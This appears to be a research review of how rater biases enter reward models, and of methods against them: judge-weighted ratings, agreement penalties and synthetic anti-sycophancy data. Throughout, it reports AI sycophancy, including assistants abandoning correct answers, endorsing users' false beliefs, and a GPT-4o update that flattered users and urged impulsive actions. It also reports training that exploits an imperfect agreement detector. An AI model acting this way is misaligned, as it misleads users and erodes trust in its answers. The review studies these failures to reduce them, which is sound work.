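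A β of zero or above can cancel a rating but can't reverse it. If all four raters choose the biased answer, the judge can at most remove the pair from the data, and the reward model has to learn the right order from other pairs. Flipping-Aware Direct Preference Optimization, a method from Xu, Ye and colleagues, instead gives each rating its own probability of having been flipped, meaning that it records the opposite of what the rater intended. In a model of this kind, a vote for the biased answer becomes evidence for the sound one if the estimated chance of a flip is above one half, so four wrong votes could yield the right ranking. But a mistaken estimate could also turn a good rating into evidence for the worse answer, whereas a mistaken β can at worst discard it.

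### Real questions, simulated raters

Horter and colleagues tested their method on two sets of questions that other researchers had written to expose cognitive biases in language models. The smaller set, BRU, comes from *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A psychologist developed its 205 multiple-choice questions, which cover eight biases, with help from a medical data expert. In one, a player has drawn 99 virtual cards without getting a rare card that turns up 1% of the time, and the question is whether the chance on the next draw is above, below or equal to 1%. Each question has a reference label. To get a biased answer to compare with it, Horter and colleagues asked a language model which option best fitted the bias being tested.

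The larger set, CogBias, comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). It has 30,000 test cases, covering 30 biases in 200 management scenarios. People wrote the templates, and OpenAI's GPT-4o filled in the details. In a test for anchoring, a marketing manager decides how much of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. One version asks for the percentage directly, while the other first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. The bias score measures how much the answer changes between the two versions. Horter and colleagues treated the least biased option as the reference label and paired it with the most biased one. They left out stereotyping, which they considered a social bias, and kept 29,000 cases, 2,900 of them for testing. Malberg and colleagues had asked people not to train models on the data,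 but gave Horter and colleagues permission.

No human raters took part. The researchers included each training question four times, once with the sound answer marked as preferred and three times with the biased one. They trained a reward model on these labels, starting from the small open model Mistral 7B, and then trained another copy of Mistral 7B to earn high reward. They measured accuracy as the share of the second model's answers to new questions that matched the reference labels.

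### Results at different levels of bias

On CogBias, the model trained with judge-based weights gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for Mistral 7B before this training. With β fixed at 1, accuracy fell to 1.8%, even though a quarter of the ratings had favored the sound answer. As in the flattery example, training against the reward model amplified the raters' bias. Accuracy was about as low with β set to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, or chosen at random for each question. All of these settings weight the ratings within a question equally, so, as in the four-ratings calculation, the three biased ratings still outweigh the sound one.

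Horter and colleagues repeated the experiment with other mixtures of ratings.

| Biased ratings per sound rating | Accuracy with β fixed at 1 | Accuracy with judge-based β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |
| Varying at random between questions | 49.3% | 83.7% |

Guessing between the two answers would score 50%, so at five to one the method did little better than chance, though still better than the untrained model. One would expect this decline if each extra biased rating raises the factor by which the weights must differ.

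The even split is the most revealing row because one vote for each answer gives no information about which is better. Everything the model learned about that must have come from the judge. The model's accuracy was 82.7%, almost the same as the judge's own 82.2% on a separate set of questions. At three to one and five to one, the votes favored the worse answer and the judge had to overcome them. The simulated ratings in these experiments were therefore at best uninformative, and a reward model trained only on the judge's verdicts might have done as well or better. None of the baselines tested this. The method should do better than simply replacing raters with an AI judge when raters know things the judge doesn't, but showing that would take a different experiment.

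A second model, Qwen3-8B, also improved on CogBias, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 60.0%. The training did not noticeably damage other abilities. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, Mistral's score fell by half a percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

The results on BRU are weaker. The trained model's accuracy was 49.2%, far above the 9–10% that fixed weights produced but only 8.3 points above the untrained model's. With 21 test questions, that 8.3-point difference was not statistically significant. The same model showed some transfer to new material, scoring 44.3% on 100 anchoring questions from CogBias, compared with 37.7% before training. This difference was significant, but both scores are worse than guessing.

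### How good the judge has to be

Horter and colleagues conclude that coping with human inconsistency "does not require perfect models of cognition." Their experiments support this in one sense, because the judge only had to pick which of two answers looked more biased. It needed no account of why people fall for anchoring or how strongly it affects them.

But the judge did have to identify the bias correctly. Across the 29 biases in CogBias, the gain over fixed weights closely tracked the judge's accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. For the 21 biases that the judge identified correctly more than 85% of the time, the model's accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points. For the four where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, it rose by at most one point. The overall figure of 67.6% therefore averages many biases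 that the model learned to avoid almost completely and a few on which it barely improved.

The researchers were reassured that performance didn't get worse on the four biases the judge missed. But they were comparing it with a model that scored 1.8% overall, so it had almost no room to fall. Someone deciding whether to train on biased ratings at all would want to compare it with the untrained model, which scored 42.4% across all the biases. By that comparison, a bias the judge can't detect could do a lot of harm.

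They also tested how much noise the method could tolerate. They added random errors to the judge's scores on 2,900 validation pairs until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, then recalculated the weights. The ratio of the average difference between the two weights when the judge was right to the average difference when it was wrong fell from 1.84 to 1.12. It stayed above 1, which they took to mean that the weights still did more good than harm. But they did not retrain any model on the noisier scores, and a ratio above 1 does not ensure that the weights overcome a biased majority. For example, weights of 0.9 for the sound rating and 0.4 for each biased one would count as a large benefit on this measure, but three biased ratings would still outweigh the sound one by 1.2 to 0.9.

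The judge also had help from reference labels. On BRU, the judge was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which picked out the more biased answer 98% of the time without any adjustment. CogBias was too large to use that model, so Horter and colleagues used a version of Mistral 7B, asking about each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer shown first. For some biases, this smaller judge systematically rated the less biased answer as more biased. They used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find where this happened and reversed those scores. They also used labeled validation data to choose k and θ for CogBias. This is far less labeling than 29,000 cases would need, but without it nobody could have known which scores to reverse. A developer using the method on ratings of tact or tone would have to find such labeled examples first.

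It is harder to establish how often real ratings are wrong, because nobody marked the bad ones in advance. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared human ratings with the verdicts of a committee of reward models and found low or no agreement on more than 25% of the data. They took this as a sign of widespread unreliability. The comparison is useful for finding careless ratings, but it could easily miss a bias that most raters share, because reward models learn from human ratings and may pick up the same bias.

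### Deciding which choices are biased

Every question in Horter and colleagues' experiments had a reference label, but some of the labels are debatable. In one BRU question, 35% of a technology company's employees are engineers and 65% are salespeople, and an employee has won the company's technology innovation competition. The task is to say which department the employee is most likely from. The reference label is sales, because there are more salespeople. GPT-4 answered engineering because engineers would have an advantage in such a contest, and Zhong and colleagues recorded this as the base rate fallacy, the error of neglecting how common each group is.

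GPT-4's answer is correct if an engineer is more than about 1.9 times (65/35) as likely to win as a salesperson, which seems quite plausible. Another question is about a runner who has failed to take the lead in several races. According to the reference label, the runner's chance of leading the next race is the same as before, as though past results carried no information about ability. If a judge trained or calibrated on such labels gave less weight to raters who disagreed, it would suppress reasonable judgments, and this would register as progress on the accuracy measure.

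The CogBias labels identify the budget least affected by the number 87, which isn't necessarily the right budget. Zhong and colleagues themselves argue against trying to remove every bias, since some mental shortcuts lead to good decisions with little effort.

Horter and colleagues ask what it could mean to recover a person's true preference when the person expressed a different one, and they acknowledge that letting a language model decide what is true, against explicit feedback, risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that shortcuts which save people effort shouldn't pass into an AI system unexamined, because its users may accept its answers with little questioning.

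This reply is convincing for the Linda problem, because logic settles the answer and most people who chose the wrong option would probably accept the correction once someone explained it. It is much less convincing when a rater prefers a gentler answer to a more accurate one. Part of that preference may reflect something the rater really values, and a judge that labels all of it bias decides that question for the rater.

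The reply also assumes there is a true preference to recover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) disputes this for some ratings. It draws on survey research going back to the 1960s, in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave barely related answers. Some had no opinion and answered to be cooperative, while in other studies people formed a preference on the spot from whatever came to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating or rewording questions and giving less weight to ratings that change. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

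Testing for consistency avoids some of the paternalism, because no outside judge has to know the right answer. But it can't replace the bias judge, because a rater who always prefers flattery passes every consistency test. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that people can be perfectly consistent while judging something other than what the researchers meant to ask about.

### Weighting the question instead of the choice

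An earlier method, from *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024), does not judge individual choices. Singhal and colleagues note that reward models often give too much weight to an answer's length or its agreement with the user, and too little to whether it is correct. They attribute much of this to raters who lack the knowledge or time to judge well. Their adjusted Bradley–Terry model accounts for how well a rater's feedback is expected to match the rater's real preferences. Horter and colleagues describe this line of work as adjusting for the difficulty of the rating task, estimated from clicks, time spent or a model's prediction. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained by existing methods.

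A weight shared by everyone who answers a question can't change which answer wins there, but it can help the reward model apply what it learns from easier questions to harder ones. Suppose raters compare accurate short answers with inaccurate long ones. On 100 easy questions, 80 ratings favor the accurate answer. On 100 hard ones, where raters can't check the facts, 90 favor the long answer. Counted equally, the ratings favor length by 110 to 90. If each rating of a hard question counts for only 0.2, they favor accuracy by 82 to 38, and a reward model that uses the same two features on every question will favor accuracy on the hard questions too.

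Horter and colleagues object that this also discounts good ratings. In the example, ten people chose the accurate answer even though the question was hard, and their ratings also count for only 0.2 each. These may be the most valuable ratings in the data, since they show how a careful person answers a question that most people get wrong. A judge that scores each choice could leave them at full weight.

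To support the objection, they compared versions of their own method on BRU. Weights based on the rater's choice gave 54.6% accuracy, and weights based on both the choice and the situation gave 50.2%, a difference of less than one test question. Weights based on the situation alone gave 9.4%, no better than the 9.9% from a fixed β of 1.

That last result is weak evidence against Singhal and colleagues. Every BRU question is designed to mislead, and the simulated raters were misled on each at the same three-to-one rate, so the reward model had no easier questions to learn from. With one weight per question, the biased ratings were bound to outweigh the correct ones. A fair comparison would include questions that raters mostly get right.

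## Raters who favor agreement, and a penalty to offset them

Weighting ratings one at a time requires a judge that can recognize each biased choice. If designers already know how raters are biased, they can instead leave the ratings unchanged and correct the reward that the model learns from them. Researchers have developed this approach in most detail for raters who favor answers that agree with the user.

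### What raters prefer when the user has an opinion

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found that all five tended to side with the user. A user who suggested a wrong answer, while admitting to being unsure, could cut an assistant's accuracy on factual questions by as much as 27%. When users questioned its correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time.

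All five assistants had learned partly from human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the ratings. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more concise or closer to the user's beliefs, and scored each feature +1, 0 or −1. The researchers then fitted the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of these scores in place of the value gap, so that each weight measures how much a feature helps an answer when the other features are equal. The fitted formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the ratings left out of the fitting, close to the figure of about 72% for a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

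No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also helped. Training can enlarge a six-point effect, as it did the 60% vote for flattery. If agreement raises an answer's chance from 50% to 56%, a model that starts out giving the two answers equally often would give the agreeing one 77% of the time after training at κ = 5.

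The regression relies on GPT-4 to identify which answer is more truthful. Because users are often right, an answer that agrees with the user can also be the more accurate one. If GPT-4 missed that, the regression would attribute raters' votes to agreement when they had voted for accuracy.

Another experiment avoids this problem because the user was always wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote replies that agreed with or corrected each one. For a user who thinks the sun looks yellow from space, the agreeing reply invented camera filters to explain why it looks white in NASA's photographs. The researchers made these replies persuasive by generating 4,096 for each misconception and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest.

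The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a reply that agreed with a user's false belief to a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure probably overstates the problem, since a bare correction could be as short as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me." The reward model usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeing reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also usually chose the explained correction, and did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers were not the users being flattered, so their mistakes probably came from not knowing the answer.

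Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. The researchers used best-of-N selection, in which a system writes N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. With N up to 32, this reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. The same reward model reduced them more when the researchers added an explicit request for truthful answers to the conversation. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. A theory of how ratings cause sycophancy therefore has to explain why optimization sometimes reduces it.

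### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

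Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Such trials count thumbs-up clicks among their measures, so they could easily share the bias that the clicks had put into training. The episode is weaker evidence about how much the clicks contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its account an early assessment.

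### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions under which optimizing a reward makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and sort the model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. Let p be the share of agreeing answers before training. As in the flattery example, ideal training weights each answer's probability by exp(κ × reward). If m₁ is the average of exp(κ × reward) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average among correcting answers, then

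share of agreeing answers after training = p·m₁ / [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀]

Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀, which happens when agreeing answers make up a larger share of high-reward answers than of all answers. The size of the increase also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If m₁/m₀ is 2.2, a model that agrees 30% of the time goes up to 49%, but one that agrees 1% of the time only reaches 2%. Training therefore adds little sycophancy to a model that is confident of the facts, because such a model is rarely sycophantic to begin with.

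When κ is small, exp(κ × reward) is close to 1 + κ × reward, so comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough. When κ is large, the few answers with the highest rewards dominate. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case in which this reverses the direction of the effect. In a similar case, suppose every correction earns a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing answers earn 0 and the other 10% are so persuasive that they earn 3. Corrections earn more on average (1, compared with 0.3 for agreeing answers). If the model starts out agreeing 30% of the time, training at κ = 0.5 lowers agreement to 26%, but training at κ = 2 raises it to 71%. A developer who checked only the average rewards, or only a lightly trained model, would not expect this increase.

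Best-of-N selection similarly gives the highest rewards more influence as N grows, because an answer's weight depends on the share of other answers it outscores, raised to the power N − 1. This could explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results, since whether optimization adds sycophancy depends on the prompts, the model's starting answers and how strong the optimization is.

### How votes become a reward for agreement

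Shapira and colleagues asked which ratings make the learned reward favor agreement. Only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, directly compare the two kinds of answer. The average tilt is the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, averaged over the mixed pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the votes exactly and there are enough votes, the average tilt equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. In the running example, where 60% of raters choose the flattering answer, the tilt is +0.41, and light training makes flattery more common.

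The average has to use log-odds because averaging vote shares can give the opposite result. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1%. Agreeing answers then win 54% of the votes overall, but their average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favors correction.

Real votes do not follow the formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward still favors agreement if the tilt is large compared with the reward model's average error in predicting votes on mixed pairs. For example, if all vote shares are between 10% and 90% and the predictions are off by an average of 2 percentage points, a tilt above 0.02/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.22 is enough. The tilt for the 60% vote is above this threshold, but the tilt for a 55% vote is 0.20, which is below it.

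Raters may favor agreement because they find it kinder, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they hold the same false belief and reward the answer that matches it. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that this bias is greatest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as happens with approval buttons. If they are right, developers could reduce the bias by having different people write the prompts and rate the answers.

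### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user, and 64 corrections by instructing it to put accuracy first. They scored all 128 with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons.

On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the correcting ones. This share was similar across three reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one.

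Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others. A reward model can be expected to select what it scores highly, but here the gaps measured on instructed answers also predicted the effect of selection on answers written without such instructions. They also found that a model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from.

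The two instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content. An answer written to support the user may sound warmer or more certain, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or how positive the tone was. Some of the measured gap could therefore reflect a preference for style. They also measured the tilt in reward models, not in the raters' votes, so the link from votes to reward rests on the theorems.

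### The smallest penalty that prevents an increase

Shapira and colleagues then asked how to change the reward so that training no longer increases agreement. Subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer. Since exp(κ(reward − λ)) = exp(−κλ) × exp(κ × reward), this multiplies m₁ by exp(−κλ). The share of agreeing answers stays where it started if exp(−κλ)·m₁ = m₀, which gives

λ = (1/κ) × ln(m₁/m₀)

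If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training does not increase agreement and the penalty is zero.

Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1.0, every correction has a reward of 0.6, κ is 2, and the model agrees 30% of the time before training. The odds of agreement start at 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. Training multiplies them by exp(2 × 0.4) = 2.23, which raises them to 0.95, so the model now agrees 49% of the time. The formula gives a penalty of λ = ½ × ln(2.23) = 0.4. Subtracting this penalty from the reward for agreeing answers lowers it to 0.6, the same as for corrections, so training leaves agreement at 30%.

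When rewards vary within each group, the penalty depends on more than the difference in average reward. In the example with a few very persuasive answers, corrections have the higher average reward, but at κ = 2 the formula still gives a penalty of 0.86.

The penalty keeps the model from agreeing with the user's false belief more often than the original model did, while staying as close as possible, by KL divergence, to the result of ordinary training. For a given prompt, it lowers the reward for every agreeing answer by the same amount, so training still favors a clear agreeing answer over a muddled one, and a clear correction over a muddled one. Setting a separate penalty for each prompt, as the formula does, would take a lot of computation on a large scale and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore derive a single penalty that keeps agreement at its starting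 level on average.

The penalty corrects a reward without estimating the raters' bias. It cancels whatever part of the reward would push agreement above the model's level before training, including anything raters value about agreement for its own sake. The designer has to assume that the original level is acceptable, which ratings cannot confirm.

### What the penalty requires

The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so someone has to know which beliefs are false. If developers applied it to every prompt, they would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. Reference labels can identify false beliefs in trivia questions, but not in much of what people discuss with an assistant. Even the test questions include doubtful cases, such as one shown by Shapira and colleagues in which the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

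The penalty also requires a detector that can tell whether an answer agrees. The detector could be a small classifier or a language model acting as a judge, but agreement is often implicit, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may exploit its errors. Suppose that, in the example above, the detector misses one in five agreeing answers, so those answers keep their reward of 1.0. At κ = 2, agreement rises only from 30% to 35%. At κ = 10, it rises to 83%, and nearly all of the agreeing answers are ones the detector misses.

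Even with a perfect detector, the penalty would only return the model's agreement to its starting level, 30% in the example. A larger penalty would reduce it further, to 16% at λ = 0.8, but the formula doesn't determine how large the penalty should be. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They consider reducing sycophancy relatively straightforward given a reliable detector, and they leave open the more important question of whether their minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than cruder penalties do.

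The general approach has some experimental support. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity, to find markers of sycophancy inside a reward model. They subtracted a penalty based on the probe's output from the reward, and optimizing for this adjusted reward reduced sycophancy in several open models. According to Shapira and colleagues, the optimization was best-of-N selection, so the experiments do not show how well the probe would work when training adjusts a model's weights against it.

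### How much sycophancy comes before the ratings

A penalty on the reward reduces sycophancy only to the extent that optimizing the reward causes it. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. Three papers from October and November 2026 examine how much ratings contribute to sycophancy.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. The stages were learning from raw text, which produces a base model, imitating example answers, and preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. They used three tests:

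- SycEval asks mathematical and medical questions and measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user argues for a wrong one.
- A set of questions by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model sides with an opinion the user has stated, where 50% would be neutral.
- ELEPHANT asks for personal advice and measures habits such as validating the user's feelings and accepting the user's framing.

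| Test | Model | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
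| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine cases, the model had reached at least 92% of its later score before preference training began. Preference training raised the score by an average of 4.2 percentage points in four cases, three of which involved OLMo 3. The largest increase after training on example answers came from a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which raised OLMo 3's score on opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%.

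Some changes were larger than the averages suggest. ELEPHANT includes posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. On these posts, preference training raised the rate at which OLMo 3 validated the poster's feelings from 74% to 88%, and the rate at which it avoided direct advice from 66% to 84%. It also lowered the rate at which the model accepted the poster's framing from 88% to 71%. The summary score leaves out the changes in advice and framing. Anyone designing a penalty for "agreement" would need to specify which of these habits to penalize.

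Yang and colleagues also examined the training data. They identified a direction in each model's internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each data set activated it. In two of the three model families, example answers and preference data activated it about equally on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many example answers, so the researchers infer that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy from example answers. Counting examples may understate the effect of preference data, since preference training teaches the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer, and the chosen answers activated the sycophancy direction more strongly in all three families.

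Their study cannot completely rule out the raters as a source of the bias, because other AI models wrote many of the example answers. Those models had been through preference training, so the models in the study could have picked up a bias in earlier ratings by imitating them. After learning from example answers, the three models validated the asker's feelings on ELEPHANT's advice questions 65–84% of the time, compared with 19% for people who answered the questions. The models were clearly not learning to write like ordinary advice-givers. Preference training also does not always use human ratings. Tülu 3's developers had a language model judge most of their comparisons.

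### Two kinds of giving way

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured only how often a model changed its answer. That rate depends on both how strongly the user's claim influences the model and how firmly the model held its original answer. Yao and colleagues measure firmness as the log-odds of the model's own answer against the one the user suggests, and the "push" as how much the suggestion reduces those log-odds. For example, a base model might give its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, which gives log-odds of ln(3) = 1.10. After further training, the probabilities might be 95% and 1%, which gives log-odds of 4.55. A push of 2 would change the base model's answer but not the further-trained model's, although the user influenced both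 equally.

Researchers tested 13 versions of models from five families on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. Some of this is reasonable, since a professor's opinion is evidence. When a user objected to a model's answer without offering a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept their answer. Every model with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model, however firmly it had held them. If the objection named an alternative, most of these further-trained models abandoned firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones, which looks more like compliance than a response to evidence.

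Base models gave in 59–78% of the time in SycEval, which seems to conflict with this. But every SycEval rebuttal includes a wrong answer, and half of the rebuttals appear before the question, so the test largely measures deference to a claim. Yao and colleagues also found this deference in base models. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that sycophancy comes early may therefore hold better for deference to a claim than for giving in to a bare objection.

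### Whether raters favor agreement when it is wrong

A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) took this into account in examining three sets of human comparisons: crowdworkers' choices in HH-RLHF, votes from users of a public website in Chatbot Arena, and choices by people in five countries in Community Alignment. A language model graded 41,783 interactions for whether the user's claim was valid and how agreeable each answer was on a seven-step scale. On a test set of 299 answers, its labels for inappropriate agreement matched the human majority 92% of the time.

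| Data set | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak, partly because ties were the most common result. It looks stronger without the ties. When two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60% in the running example, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. These figures do not control for accuracy or other qualities, and they include claims that it was correct to agree with.

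For valid factual claims, the difference was +14.5 points in HH-RLHF and +14.2 in Chatbot Arena, as one would hope. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, it was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's raters, who are visitors to a public website, strongly favored agreement with these invalid claims, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored correction. The data sets contain different people, prompts and instructions, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data before training.

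Even when raters favor agreement for good reasons, such as a claim being valid, the model may learn a broader link between agreement and reward, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out. A reward model that can't tell true claims from false ones would then reward agreement with both. Removing the raters' mistakes would not prevent this error, because it arises when the reward model generalizes.

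They also produced agreement without human ratings. When they trained a small model against an AI judge, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher if the judge's instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness than if they played those values down. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points without any training.

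These findings narrow the case against ratings. Some raters favor agreement even when it is wrong, and training can amplify this, but much of the sycophancy exists before preference training starts. Ratings also do little to remove it. Sharma and colleagues noted that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it out of Claude 2, but Claude 2 remained sycophantic. In Yang and colleagues' nine cases, preference training never lowered a score by more than 5.8 points.

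A penalty that restores the starting level would therefore leave most of the problem. OLMo 3's sycophancy rate on SycEval rose from 60.5% to 63.8% during preference training. A perfectly set penalty could undo that increase, but the rate would still be 60.5%. To lower it further, developers would need a larger penalty or different training examples, such as synthetic ones in which the user's opinion doesn't affect what is true.

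## Synthetic data that teaches a model to ignore the user's opinion

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, generated such examples automatically and trained Google's PaLM models on them. A developer who uses this method after preference training keeps the same raters, ratings and reward model, and offsets their effect on the finished system. The method can also offset sycophancy that ratings didn't cause. The models in the experiment had learned to follow instructions from example answers, without preference training, and this instruction training alone made the smallest model repeat users' opinions 26.0% more often.

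### Building an example from a labeled sentence

The short texts came from 17 public data sets with labels for such things as whether a film review is positive, whether a tweet is ironic, or whether two questions mean the same thing. If a data set labels the sentence "this movie is great" as positive sentiment, a program turns the sentence and its label into either a true claim (that the sentence is positive sentiment) or a false one (that it is not).

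The program then invents a user. In the paper's example, Daniel Acevedo, a 69-year-old Stanford professor with a linguistics doctorate from MIT, disagrees with the true claim. The prompt introduces him, states his disagreement, repeats the claim and asks the model to choose between (A) Agree and (B) Disagree. The model learns to answer (A) because the claim is true according to the label.

The program randomly picks the user's details, the user's opinion and the order of the options, so one sentence can produce four kinds of example.

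| Claim about "this movie is great" | Invented user | Answer the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| It is positive sentiment | Agrees | Agree |
| It is positive sentiment | Disagrees | Agree |
| It is not positive sentiment | Agrees | Disagree |
| It is not positive sentiment | Disagrees | Disagree |

The user is right half the time, so a model that always agrees or always disagrees with the user gets half the answers wrong.

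Wei and colleagues started from 100,000 examples and mixed them five to one with ordinary instruction data to keep the models from forgetting other skills. Training took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by between −1.6% and +0.6%.

### Removing claims the model cannot judge

Before training, the researchers showed each model the claims on their own and removed every example whose claim the model misjudged. They expected the method to fail without this filter. The correct answer matches the user's opinion half the time, and a model that doesn't know whether a claim is true can't tell from the prompt when they match, so it can only guess. Since every training example contains an opinion, the model may learn to guess whenever a user states one.

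The experiments supported this. With the filter, a 62-billion-parameter model rejected false sums almost perfectly, even when the user endorsed them, but without it the model behaved erratically. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, did badly either way, and Wei and colleagues suspected it had passed the filter by luck.

Some arithmetic makes their suspicion plausible. If a model knows 80% of the claims and guesses the rest, it will guess half of those correctly, so the filter keeps 90% of the claims, and one in nine of those is a lucky guess. If the model knows only 20%, the filter works much less well, because it keeps 60% of the claims and two thirds of those are lucky guesses.

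After filtering, the label always matches the answer the model gave when no user was present. The training therefore teaches the model to keep that answer when a user states an opinion, and adds no knowledge about the claims.

### What changed in the 2023 models

Wei and colleagues tested the models on survey questions about politics, philosophy and language research, which have no correct answer. After training, the models repeated the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The smallest model's reduction was 8.8%, about a third of the increase caused by instruction training. The training data contained only claims with a definite answer, so the effect carried over to matters of opinion. It was largest on language research, whose prompts most resembled the training template, and smaller on philosophy and politics.

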